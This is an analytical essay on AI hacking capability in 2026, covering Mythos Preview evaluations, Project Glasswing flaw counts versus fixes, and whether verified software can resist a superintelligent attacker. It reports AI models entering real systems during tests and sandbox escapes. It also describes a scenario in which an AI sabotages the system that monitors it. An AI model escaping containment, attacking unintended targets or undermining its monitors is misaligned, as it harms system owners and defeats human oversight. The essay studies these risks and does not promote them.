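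The security expert Bruce Schneier and two colleagues expected AI to help attackers first. In Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, they wrote that defenders have always relied on having some time to install fixes, and that AI could take that time away. Later, companies might find and repair bugs automatically as they write software. Customers might also have AI repair software they bought, although it is unclear who would be responsible if a repair went wrong. The essay presented all of this as speculation, but there is now some evidence about the early stages.

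### How well AI could hack in 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and reported that the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company did not release the model to the public. Its Project Glasswing gave access to organizations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network, where a complete takeover requires 32 steps and would take people about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

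AI 2027 forecast that in December 2026, AI would succeed half the time at hacking tasks that take a team of five people five hours, or 25 hours of work in total. On this one test, AI hacking in April was close to the scenario's schedule. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not tell whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

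Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguished finding a flaw from working out how to use it in an attack, two skills that people often confuse. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure the use of known flaws, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws on public record at 21 notable organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in model credits, so the increase may be due more to how much the organizations searched than to Mythos Preview's skill at finding flaws. Older models could also recognize some of the flaws Anthropic had used as examples. Epoch AI thought the clearest improvements were fewer false alarms and better judgement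 about which flaws were serious.

### Is the supply of bugs running out?

Buterin's endgame requires bugs to become rare in important programs. The best sign of this came from curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, whose developers had already used several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, according to Epoch AI. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) noted that curl's developers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner by November. Up to 15 of the reports could therefore still be real.

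In Firefox, by contrast, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in one version, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in a recent version. A program can evidently contain hundreds of flaws that one model misses and the next one finds. Mozilla nevertheless thinks AI could put an end to zero-day flaws, which attackers can use before the developer knows about them, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. This is plausible for a company that can fix the flaws it finds, but nobody knows how many a superintelligence would find in the current Firefox.

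In less well-staffed projects, flaws have been found far faster than they have been fixed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that progress was now limited by how fast people could check, report and fix them. Most of the findings seem to be real. Reviewers examined 1,752 apparently serious flaws in open-source software and confirmed 90.6% as genuine and 62.4% as serious. A serious flaw took about two weeks to fix on average, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*, and some developers asked Anthropic to slow down.

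The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October. Anthropic's public list of fixes grew much more slowly. Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) quoted a total of 97 fixes in May, out of 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported to developers. In November, VulnCheck counted 217 fixes among 37,966 findings. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

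*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) presented the 217 fixes as the whole project's total. That cannot be right, since Mozilla alone fixed 271. The list probably omits most fixes partners made to their own software, and it may also miss some in open-source projects. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier found the low number of fixes suspicious and criticized Anthropic for asking people to trust its figures without the details behind them.

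Even if the true number of fixes is many times higher, thousands of known flaws remain open. Anthropic has kept most of them private. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly recorded flaws to Anthropic and knew of attackers using only two. But secrecy gives little protection against an attacker whose AI can find the same flaws. If developers kept fixing flaws at their 2026 pace, a nine-month takeoff would end long before they had repaired the world's software.

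### Old machines, wrong settings and deceived people

Many machines never get security fixes. A hospital scanner or a home router may run for years after its maker stops supporting it. Even a program that has been proven correct is open to anyone if its owner misconfigures it. An AI attacker running many copies of itself can try millions of such machines and use the ones it breaks into to reach others.

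In 2026, configuration mistakes helped AI models break into real systems that nobody had meant them to attack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases that occurred during hacking tests. The Claude models were told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their targets were real. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

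Other developers have had similar incidents. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, CNN and The Indian Express reported. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

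These incidents are good evidence that AI well below superintelligence can get into some real systems, and that even leading AI companies make basic mistakes in containing it. They are much weaker evidence about the best-defended systems, which these models were not trying to enter. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that Anthropic's November model was better at finding flaws but less prone to leave its test environment. That improvement in behaviour does not make the test environment more secure against a model that tries to escape.

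A superintelligence could also get in by deceiving employees. If each employee with access to a secret has a 0.1% chance of falling for a well-made deception, then with 2,000 employees, the number Dean expected at OpenBrain in late 2026, there is an 86% chance that at least one is deceived. With 100, the number for late 2027, the chance is about 10%. The real risk might be far higher, because a superintelligence could study each person and try repeatedly. Companies can reduce it by requiring several people to approve anything important, but a proof about the software can't show whether those people have been misled.

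### When a hacking superintelligence and secure software can both exist

A superintelligence might be able to break into most of the world's computers and still fail against a particular one. For example, the program that controls a power station could be small enough to verify completely, from the signals it receives to the commands it sends. Its keys could be too long to guess, and changes could require several people to be present. If the specification covers everything that matters and the hardware behaves as the proof assumes, more intelligence does not help an attacker, because the program has no mistakes to find.

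To secure a whole country, defenders would also have to replace or disconnect old machines and install fixes within hours. They would need an AI about as good at finding bugs as the attacker's, or enough of a head start to repair important systems before the attacker's AI is available. A decade might be long enough, but patching rates in 2026 suggest that nine months would not be.

The AI defending a system must also not be the one attacking it. In AI 2027, OpenBrain puts Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity. In the scenario's race ending, Agent-5 later designs much of the system that monitors it, while trying to sabotage that system. OpenBrain could instead have kept an older model in charge of security, had people write the specifications, and required a machine-checked proof for every change to the critical code, but this would have slowed its research in a close race.
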